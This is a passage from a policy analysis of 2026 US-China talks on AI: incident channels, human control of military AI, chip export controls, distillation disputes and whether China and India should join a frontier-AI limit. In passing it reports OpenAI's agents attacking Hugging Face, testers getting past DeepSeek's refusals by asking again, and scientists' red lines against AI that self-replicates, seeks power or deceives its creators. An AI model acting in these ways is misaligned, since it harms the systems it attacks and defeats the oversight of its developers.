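| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention of an agreed term |

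The close match suggests that officials negotiated the substance together and let each government choose its own vocabulary. Trump wrote after the talks that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry would neither confirm nor deny this, and said it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording. The ministry itself continued to use "artificial intelligence".

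This difference is harmless in a dialogue, where officials can ask what the other side means, but it would be dangerous in a treaty. If one text limited "super intelligence" and the other limited "artificial intelligence", a government accused of a breach could argue that the rule applied only to systems beyond human ability. The parties would have to agree on one definition.

The two governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", Stan reports. On 28 September, Guo presented the dialogue as an important pathway to AI that benefits everyone and called for the UN to have the central role in governing the technology, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway'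 for global governance*. Both positions are compatible with holding talks, but they would conflict if the two sides had to decide who should run an inspectorate.

Bessent has described a practical agenda between these positions. According to Yeni Şafak, he suggested that the talks could cover responses to autonomous agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. These are good subjects for rivals to discuss because neither government gains when a criminal group acquires these capabilities.

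Neither text defines an incident, so one government could not prove that the other had broken the agreement by staying silent. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two governments have agreed to create a channel, but there is no public evidence that it works.

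After the eight items, the Chinese text adds that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough at the summit, but cited analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. The Chinese summary does not mention AI in connection with the memorandum, but the memorandum could matter more than the AI channel in a military emergency, since officers would need to reach each other before anyone knew whether software had caused the emergency.

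### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' summit. Bessent described the best-known result in a CNBC interview the next day, saying that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding.

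Bessent described it in three ways that differ in scope. He first said, as The Straits Times and other outlets quote him, that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence he added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he spoke of human involvement before the launch of any "major military operation". The first version would cover a drone choosing between two targets, while the last might cover only the order that starts a campaign. He did not define "major" or "involved", so an officer who approved hundreds of machine recommendations an hour might satisfy all three versions.

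In the Chinese account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays from Xinhua, Xi called for keeping AI in general under human control. This is consistent with Bessent's account but does not confirm a specific promise about military operations. The safest reading is that both leaders endorsed the general principle and that only the American side has publicly described a military rule.

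The Lima affirmation is therefore stronger evidence of a shared commitment, though it covers much less. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work. Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*, for The Epoch Times, that the White House did not answer a request for further comment.

Both armed forces also have reasons to interpret the understanding loosely. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. In the United States, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of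 AI and drones, Frudd reports. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgement in the armed forces, but Congress had not passed them. Such a law would give Beijing something more solid to examine than an interview, even if Beijing could not see how American units applied it.

### Guardrails without a slowdown

In November, Trump spoke against controls on AI but also supported moderate safety rules. At the APEC summit he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA. He also called AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that people had to watch. At the White House on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as the rules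 did not destroy trillions of dollars of value.

Much of this is consistent if Trump objects to rules from an international body but would accept mild ones that he negotiates directly with Xi. In that case, the United States would reject a UN inspectorate but might consider a bilateral rule with low commercial costs. His words at APEC, however, "anything to control or stifle", could exclude a bilateral limit as well. The tone had changed since September, when The Straits Times reported that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. It is impossible to tell whether the policy had changed, because neither government had published the text of a guardrail.

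Trump has been much clearer about the pace of AI development. After the September summit he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reports. After Shenzhen, Bessent likewise told CNBC that the United States had to stay ahead, and that the best defence against attacks using Chinese models was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. By this argument, a slowdown would itself be a security risk. A negotiator would have to show that a limit would hold back Chinese laboratories just as much, and that Washington could verify that it did.

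Chinese officials have been less blunt, but they have not offered to slow down either. When Guo announced the dialogue in May, he wanted the two countries to promote AI development as well as improve its governance. Chinese commentators expect tighter American controls and argue that these will push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times. Neither September text contains a commitment to delay a model, cap a training run or restrict a release.

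The military understanding was possible because, as Bessent told CNBC, keeping a human involved had "nothing to do with competition". The same is broadly true of the dialogue and the incident channel. Both governments accepted these steps quickly once their leaders wanted them. A verified limit would directly affect the competition, and there is no public sign that the two governments have begun negotiating one.

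Chris McGuire, who would like to see constraints on both countries, has suggested that the September results may be close to the most the two can currently agree on. In remarks that VOA reported, he argued that the United States leads but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This explains much of their reluctance to accept limits, since the United States does not want to give up its lead and China does not want to make that lead permanent. But it does not show that limits are impossible. The governments have made little visible progress on technical checks, so nobody knows whether they would reject a limit they could verify.

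### The November dialogue and the G20 in Miami

Both September texts included a promise of another exchange on AI by the end of November. Nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the meeting would advance the dialogue and he expected the two sides to share ways of evaluating advanced models before their release, The Straits Times reported. Experts had low expectations. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

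It is unclear whether officials held that conversation in a session of their own. The accounts of Shenzhen by VOA, The Straits Times and Frudd describe the leaders' meeting and Bessent's interview, but none mentions a separate session of the dialogue, a list of participants or an exchange of testing methods. The leaders' discussion may have served as the promised exchange, or officials may have met without publicity. Publishing a dated agenda or a short joint summary would settle the matter and take either government very little effort.

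The G20 summit in Miami in December gives Trump and Xi another opportunity to agree on AI. According to the Chinese text of September, they intended to attend each other's summits, which would make Miami their fourth meeting of the year. Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so an agreement by the whole group looks unlikely. A further bilateral step is more plausible, perhaps a definition of an incident or a named contact on each side. However, the negotiators will also have trade to deal with. Mint reports that the two countries extended their trade truce by only two months beyond 10 November, so it would run out in early January, a few weeks after Miami.

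## Whether to include China

An agreement without China could still set testing standards or coordinate responses to incidents. If it also capped what its members could build, it would last only until Chinese developers reached the cap. How long that would take depends on how far they are behind the members' developers and on what helps them keep up.

### How far behind China is

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, by an average of four months. On Epoch's index, which combines many benchmark tests into one score, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

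In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, measured hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. Open models had trailed closed ones by six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

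Epoch and AISI compared open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. Their results work as a rough national comparison only because the leading open models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American. Developers in either country may have stronger unreleased models. Neither study covers military systems or the supply of AI chips, so neither can show whether China could train a much larger next generation. AISI adds that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that two American models made in April 2026.

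The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for, and finds that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, objects that Epoch and the US government's testing centre use simple set-ups, without the coding tools the models are trained to use. Trump claimed in September that the United States led by at least a year and perhaps a year and a half, according to CBS News. A negotiator could reasonably plan for anything between four months and a year.

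China could lag the frontier by four months and still need longer than that to catch up if the frontier stopped moving. Between November 2025 and April 2026, the best model from the Beijing company Moonshot gained 6 points on Epoch's index in about five and a half months. At that pace, closing an 8-point gap would take about seven months. Moonshot has needed relatively little compute. Epoch estimates that its Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than a tenth of a more speculative estimate for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the index and GPT-5 scored 150, although GPT-5 came out almost six months earlier.

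### What including China would achieve

The main reason to include China is that a limit without it would be hard to keep. On these figures, China could probably catch up within about a year if the United States and its allies stopped improving their models. American companies would then press their government to abandon the limit, and the government would find it hard to refuse.

Opponents reply that China stays close partly by using American technology, which Washington can withhold. Reuters sources quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* say that Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, the training of a model on a rival model's outputs. Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad. If it lost all of that, it would expect the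 gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, and its next flagship could slip to mid-2027.

Withholding technology slows China's AI development but doesn't stop it. Zhipu has already released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it claims performs as well as models about three or four times its size. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips, and Paul Triolo calls 2027 the critical year for showing whether those systems can sustain long training runs. Withholding technology might make a limit workable without China for a year or two, but a longer limit would need China's agreement.

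The worldwide spread of Chinese open-weight models is another argument for inclusion. By the spring of 2026, developers had built more than 113,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen, compared with 27,000 on Meta's Llama, according to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). Chinese models are also cheap to misuse. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro and about $85 with the closed models used for comparison, though V4-Pro was less capable. Restricting only American companies would therefore leave similar abilities available to anyone a few months later.

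Signing an agreement would not remove the copies of China's open models already in circulation, however, and Beijing has reasons to keep publishing more. Open models win it users and allies in developing countries. They can also help defenders. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, safeguards in closed American models blocked the company from using them to defend itself, so it used a Chinese open model instead. China is more likely to accept tests before publication than a ban on publishing. Including China would do little to reduce the danger from open models unless the agreement covered future releases.

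Xi's repeated calls for human control of AI also favour inclusion, because a Chinese negotiator could support a rule against uncontrolled systems without contradicting him. A former Indian ambassador to China, writing in The Indian Express (*In great powers’ AI race, New Delhi’s place will depend on capabilities*), is sceptical. He points out that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, puts threats to "political security", meaning the survival of the regime, first among AI's dangers. In the former ambassador's view, the Communist Party restrains what models may say but not how fast they become more capable.

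### What Chinese law, developers and scientists do

China's binding rules mostly support the ambassador's view. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The same rules require output to reflect "core socialist values" and forbid output that undermines state power. They don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, although loss of control could begin with such a model. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks. National guidance from September 2025 goes further by addressing loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. None of these measures limits capability or training compute.

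Chinese developers have made voluntary promises much like those of Western companies. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu, promised to set up safety teams and test their models for dangerous behaviour. Zhipu had already joined American and European companies in Seoul that May in promising to define risks that would stop them from developing or deploying a model. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a detailed framework with such thresholds. Developers' practice looks weaker than their promises. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused hacking tasks only occasionally, and its testers got past the refusals by asking again.

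Scientists have come closer to agreement than their governments have. Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Chinese and Western researchers, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. In a statement from Beijing in March 2024, they said that AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own or deceive their creators. In Venice that September, they asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies and fund research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that governments could verify.

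These scientists don't speak for their governments, and their red lines cover what a system should not do but not how an inspector would check. Still, their statements give officials wording that experts on both sides have already accepted. The wider rivalry can disrupt such contacts. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had co-hosted the Beijing dialogue, on its export blacklist. American officials judged that it had developed AI models and chips for military purposes, while the academy said the decision had no factual basis, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*.

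### The case for leaving China out

China might sign an agreement and then cheat. Its government controls the press and can restrict foreigners' movements, so it could hide a data centre more easily than the United States could. But China could build the same data centre if it stayed outside the agreement, and other states would then have no Chinese declarations to compare with their own intelligence. The risk of concealment is therefore a strong reason not to restrain American developers before the checks work, but a weak reason not to negotiate with China over what the checks should be.

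The United States might also lose its lead. Trump rejects closer integration with China because, as he said in September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." A lead can contribute to safety, since a developer that is six months ahead can spend several months testing its systems without falling behind. A common ceiling on models would end that lead once China reached it. However, the lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to be cautious, and it doesn't protect against an accident in China. Limiting new chips as well as models could preserve part of the lead, but Beijing would then be agreeing by treaty to stay behind and would want something in return.

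Another reason to exclude China is that inspectors with access to an American company's computers could steal from it. Excluding China would not stop the theft by hackers and disloyal employees that American companies already face, but it would avoid adding to the risk. The American government should refuse any inspection that requires such access, even if it gets weaker evidence from China in return.

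Critics of engagement also fear that a safety agreement would make China's use of AI for surveillance and censorship look respectable. The risk would be greatest if the agreement recognised Chinese security assessments as equivalent to Western ones, because the Chinese assessments also enforce political censorship. The parties could avoid this by recognising only specific tests, such as those that check whether a model will help users make biological weapons. The United States signed arms treaties with the Soviet Union without endorsing its secret police, and governments could likewise sign a narrow AI agreement with China without endorsing its surveillance and censorship.

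### Export controls and the fear of containment

Many people in Beijing think Washington wants to slow down China rather than AI. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Global Times called his essay a "Cold War script" and accused him of wanting to widen the American lead through restrictions on China, then negotiate a mutual slowdown from a position of strength, according to The Indian Express. China's foreign ministry dismissed warnings about AI as "fear-mongering". The suspicion has some basis, because Amodei's company, Anthropic, has also argued for export controls on AI chips.

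American policy has changed direction several times. In September 2025 Washington extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to subsidiaries at least half-owned by those companies. The change could affect tens of thousands of firms, according to *Beijing's anger at 'extremely malicious' US move to ramp up pressure* (Liu, 2025). Six weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, suspended the extension until 9 November 2026. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then made it easier to get licences to sell certain chips to China.

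On 16 November 2026 the bureau tightened the controls again. The new rule targets Chinese companies that rent abroad the AI chips they cannot import. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out its main parts:

- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company with headquarters in China, or in another restricted country, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This unit combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic.
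- Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their operator later starts to provide such access.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences.
- Factories that make or package advanced chips face stricter controls.

The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. At full speed, 750 H100s would need about three months to do the computing that Epoch estimates was needed to train Kimi K2.5. A Chinese company could therefore train a model of that size while staying below the threshold, though it would take longer in practice, but it would struggle to train a much larger successor quickly enough to compete.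 Some data centres that already provide more computing than the threshold allows must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and the bureau will decide case by case.

China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion" (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the two leaders' consensus and threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*). According to The Straits Times, Bessent's Treasury Department helped draft the rule. Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, therefore shares responsibility for the restriction that most angers Beijing.

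Chen Hong, a Chinese scholar quoted by Global Times, blamed the hasty rule on domestic pressure and rivalry between American departments. Rush Doshi, who directed China policy on Biden's National Security Council, said on X that a domestic controversy over Nvidia's former chief executive had driven it. If they are right, Washington didn't plan the rule as a snub before the Shenzhen meeting. But a Chinese negotiator would then have to expect American domestic politics to disrupt other understandings too.

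Looser chip controls are also the most valuable thing Washington could offer. Roytburg reports that they were one of Xi's main requests in September. The United States could grant licences in stages as China accepted checks and complied with a limit, which would give Beijing more reason to stay in the agreement. However, every chip sold would add to the computing power that the limit had to restrain, and many members of Congress want tighter controls. But continuing to withhold chips makes verification harder, because it pushes Chinese developers towards domestic chips, which American sales records don't cover. China also has leverage, since it can restrict exports of critical minerals such as gallium and germanium.

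### Distillation, hacking and smuggling

American complaints are mainly that Chinese companies take American technology. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting its model Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, the company had counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, which it attributed to Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, among others. The White House accused Moonshot of improperly using both an Anthropic model and Nvidia chips to create Kimi K3, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's performance to its own changes in architecture.

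Chinese critics see a double standard. Fudan University points out that American universities have also trained models on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and that the American coding company Cursor built a product on Kimi K2.5 without saying so at first. It adds that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats all distillation as theft, but it doesn't justify using false accounts to get around a company's access rules. Anthropic, which supplied the figures, competes with the companies it accuses.

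Officials discussed the dispute directly at meetings in Chengdu in July. Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but they made no concrete commitments, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The dispute suggests that Beijing is slow to restrain its companies when they gain from ignoring a rival's rules. It isn't evidence that China breaks treaties, because no agreement between the two governments forbids distillation.

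Washington also accuses Chinese state hackers of breaking into telephone networks and hiding in American infrastructure so they could disrupt it in a crisis. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Beijing denies such accusations and makes its own, including that the US National Security Agency hacked China's national time service.

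Chip smuggling matters more directly to a limit on AI, because a smuggled chip is undeclared compute from the day it arrives. American authorities suspect the Singapore-based company Megaspeed International of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). American enforcement is also in doubt. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) cites reports that the Commerce Department knowingly ignored such smuggling.

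### How well each side has kept its agreements

China has a mixed record on nuclear and chemical weapons. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1992 as a recognised nuclear power. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold Pakistan magnets for uranium enrichment, but China later tightened its export rules. It has since expanded its nuclear arsenal rapidly. The NPT sets no ceiling on warheads, but it obliges members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, China has declared former production sites and received hundreds of international inspections. In its compliance reports, the United States still questions whether China declared its whole past programme and what some of its current research is for.

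In 2015 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama pledged that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets for commercial advantage, but they did not provide for inspections. The security company FireEye found fewer intrusions by Chinese groups in 2016, although the decline had begun before the pledge. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The United States could not easily prove a violation, because the pledge did not cover ordinary espionage and hackers can hide whom they work for. This history is a reason not to rely on Chinese promises that nobody can check, but it is weaker evidence of how China would behave under regular inspection.

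The United States has a different weakness, which is that it may withdraw from agreements. In 2018 Trump left the nuclear deal with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. The deal was a political commitment that the Senate had never approved, so a new president could abandon it. In 2019 the United States also left a ratified treaty with Russia, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, and its NATO allies supported the charge. The withdrawal was lawful because the treaty allowed either party to leave after six months' notice.

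The INF Treaty also came under pressure because it left out a rising power. China wasn't a party and had built many missiles of the kind the treaty barred the United States from having. American officials cited those missiles as another reason to leave. An AI limit between the United States and its allies would face the same pressure, probably much sooner, because Chinese developers are only months behind.

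The United States would therefore want evidence that China was not secretly cheating, while China would want assurance that a new American president could not collect the benefits and then leave. For that reason, China would probably resist giving up much at the start. An exchange in small steps suits both, because neither side loses much if the other stops.

### Starting with allies

The United States could write an agreement with its allies first and offer the terms to China later. They would start from a strong position because Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies supply essential parts of the chip industry. Allies could develop tests and try out inspections on each other, where a mistake would do less damage. Looser cooperation is already under way. Trump was seeking closer AI ties with India, Australia and Japan when the four countries' leaders met in Manila on 17 November,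 according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control exports of nuclear technology, is a partial precedent for starting without China. Seven countries founded it in the mid-1970s, and China joined in 2004, accepting rules that others had written. An AI agreement could not wait almost 30 years for China to join. Another difference is that a limit on frontier AI would restrict what members built for themselves, while the suppliers restricted what they sold to other countries.

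Beijing would probably see the plan as the one Global Times attributed to Amodei, in which the United States builds an advantage and then dictates terms. It could also build a rival group around its World AI Cooperation Organization, whose members, Roytburg reports, include no major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny technology to others.

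Allies should therefore start without China on work that is useful whether or not China joins, such as common tests, protection of model weights and trial inspections. They should not cap their own development without China, but they could agree in advance on a cap that takes effect only once China accepts it and the checks are ready. They should show Beijing the draft while its terms can still change, because China has little reason to accept a finished text that its rivals wrote.

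## Whether to include India

The case for including India in an agreement differs from the case for including China. Chinese developers could overtake a capped American model within about a year, but no Indian developer is close enough to do that. India matters because it hosts chips and data centres and has influence with countries that neither the United States nor China can simply tell what to do.

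### What India has

In November 2026 the Indian government unveiled three models built by Indian companies. The largest, Socket AI's EKA-1, has 26 billion parameters and learned from 7.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026). Engineers commonly estimate training compute at six operations per parameter per token:

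6 × (26 × 10^9) × (7.5 × 10^12) ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

EKA-1's estimated training compute is about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and just over 1 per cent of the 10^26 FLOP that the largest training runs probably passed in 2025. The true figure would be lower if EKA-1 uses only some of its parameters for each token.

India has more AI chips than one would expect from the models it has built. The IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, pays part of the cost when Indian researchers and start-ups rent graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of AI chip, from private companies. By June 2026, this shared pool had grown to more than 45,000 GPUs. In the first round of bidding, ten companies won approval to supply 18,693, including 12,896 Nvidia H100s, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days*.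 At full speed, those H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about three months. However, they are spread among several suppliers, and a frontier training run needs chips that are wired closely together.

Much of the pool may also be idle. Nearly 80 per cent of the GPUs go unused, according to an October analysis by the Rhodium Group, a research firm, cited in Financial Express. Few Indian start-ups train their own models, and most Indian companies run their AI work in clouds abroad. The mission has a five-year budget of 10,372 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), or a little over $1 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to invest about that much every two days in 2026. The Indian government budgeted 2,000 crore rupees for the mission in the 2025–26 financial year, then cut the figure to 800 crore.

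Private data centres will soon matter more than the government's pool. In October 2025 Google announced a $15 billion plan for a data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast, with about a gigawatt of power. If each H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, a gigawatt could run about 700,000 of them, some fifteen times as many chips as the government's pool has. Companies promised more than $250 billion of investment at India's AI summit in February 2026, according to a lawyer quoted in NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute*, but they may not build it all.

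India has made less progress on testing. The government announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025, as a hub linked to universities and companies, and advertised for a director in May 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*. On 29 July 2026 the government said it was still establishing the institute, The Free Press Journal reports. In late November officials told NDTV they were considering one. The IndiaAI Mission funds 13 research projects on subjects such as bias and deepfake detection, but safety receives about 0.2 per cent of its budget. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, says India has not yet produced an AI safety benchmark.

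Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for information technology, nevertheless counts India among the "top three or top four AI ecosystems in the world". Stanford University's index of AI activity, published in November 2025, ranks India third, which supports his claim. But the index measures the vibrancy of a country's whole AI sector, in which India's large technical workforce is a strength, so it is a poor guide to who could train the next frontier model.

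### What India wants

India objects to the United States and China settling the rules alone. On 7 October 2026, less than two weeks after Xi left Washington, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said that India and other countries should be part of the consultations that produce safety regulations. He cited the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as a reason for guardrails (Ayush, 2026, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*). The process has yet to produce any regulations, and Shrivastava did not say what limits India itself would accept.

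India prefers to discuss AI governance at the United Nations. At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July, the junior foreign minister Kirti Vardhan Singh called the UN the right place for such discussions. He also said that developing countries could not participate meaningfully until they had closed large gaps in capacity, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). This puts India closer to China's official position than to the American one. To include India in the bilateral talks, Washington would therefore have to admit a country that wants to move the subject to the UN.

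The declarations India has sponsored are mostly about access to AI. The voluntary declaration from the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, which the United States and China both endorsed, concentrates on spreading computing resources, skills and economic benefits, and sets no limit on frontier models. In September the BRICS countries, which include China but not the United States, adopted their own New Delhi Declaration under India's chairmanship. They called for wider access to AI resources, cooperation on safety and a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem", according to Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026). India could easily support a safety agreement that also widened access to AI, but one that only restricted AI would break with what India has promoted so far.

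India has relied on voluntary rules at home. Its November 2025 guidelines list "innovation over restraint" among seven principles, according to The Federal's *India's AI governance guidelines promise ambitious vision, but uneven road ahead*. In *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, Sinha (2025) quotes the ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, describing a "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation".

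The government changed course in October 2026, when Vaishnaw said that the risks had crossed a threshold and India needed a law. Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* reports that he wanted "some equivalent of stopping things if they go out of control". In mid-November, NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* cited unnamed sources who said that officials were considering separate safety requirements for the most powerful models. A week later, other officials told NDTV that they wanted to use existing laws where they could and that the consultation paper was still under internal review. A binding Indian rule on frontier AI is possible, but the government has not yet published a draft.

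### The June cut-off

On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company switched both off for every customer, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but argued that such a narrow weakness did not justify withdrawing a model used by hundreds of millions of people. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day.

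The order came soon after Anthropic had included India in its cyber defence programme and Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT services company, had announced a deal for 50,000 staff licences. Das and Aryan (2026) report in *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* that one cybersecurity executive called the order "weaponisation of technology". An official said that India would raise the matter through diplomatic channels. Two months later, a column in Mint, *India's quest for sovereign AI is off to a splendid start*, still cited the order in arguing that India needed its own models.

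The episode is good evidence of dependence but weak evidence of hostility to India, because the order also covered citizens of America's closest allies. It also doesn't show that Indian models could fill the gap. EKA-1 may be useful for specialised work on computers disconnected from the internet, but nobody would expect it to replace Mythos 5. Open-weight models are a more realistic safeguard, because a foreign government can't switch off a copy already running on an Indian server. Krishnan now also favours them for protecting Indian data. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, and the former ambassador to China who wrote in The Indian Express wants them kept out of government systems and critical infrastructure. He also cites the June order as a reason not to depend too heavily on American technology.

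India would probably ask for assured access to models in return for accepting restrictions. The agreement could require a government to give notice before withdrawing a model that members already use, except in an emergency, and to explain the reason afterwards. Without such a promise, Indian officials would have to defend a safety agreement that left an American agency free to repeat June's order.

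### Chips on Indian soil

Any scheme that tracks AI chips has to include those in India. Washington's November rule on renting chips to Chinese companies applies from about 750 H100s, and India's first round of bidding alone covered about seventeen times that number. The rule also added licence requirements for chip exports to five countries, but India was not one of them, so advanced chips may be easier to obtain there than in Malaysia or Singapore.

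India would not necessarily have to sign the agreement. It imports its advanced GPUs, so the United States could require regular reports on their location as a condition of sale. This would satisfy Washington but not Beijing, which would have to rely on American records about chips in a country friendly to the United States. A declaration from India that could be checked would be more useful to China. American leverage may also decline if India uses its own chips, which American sales records would not cover. India plans to publish a three-to-four-year roadmap for using Indian-made chips to run trained models, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*.

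Work that the agreement restricts elsewhere could also move to India. If the United States and China capped training runs at home but India stayed outside, a developer could exceed the cap by founding an Indian subsidiary and renting a large data centre there. The private hubs now planned are a more serious concern than the idle chips in the government's pool. There are 36,000 of those (80 per cent of 45,000), but they are scattered, which makes them a poor substitute for a single large cluster.

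Each government can close part of this gap without India's help by applying the limit to its own companies wherever they operate. Stopping a new company with Indian owners and foreign staff would be harder, and only Indian law could reliably do it. The gap is therefore a good reason to require India's cooperation before developers have had time to move there. It is a weaker reason to delay the first limit until India agrees, since a data centre of the necessary size takes time to build and is hard to overlook.

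### Legitimacy and neutrality

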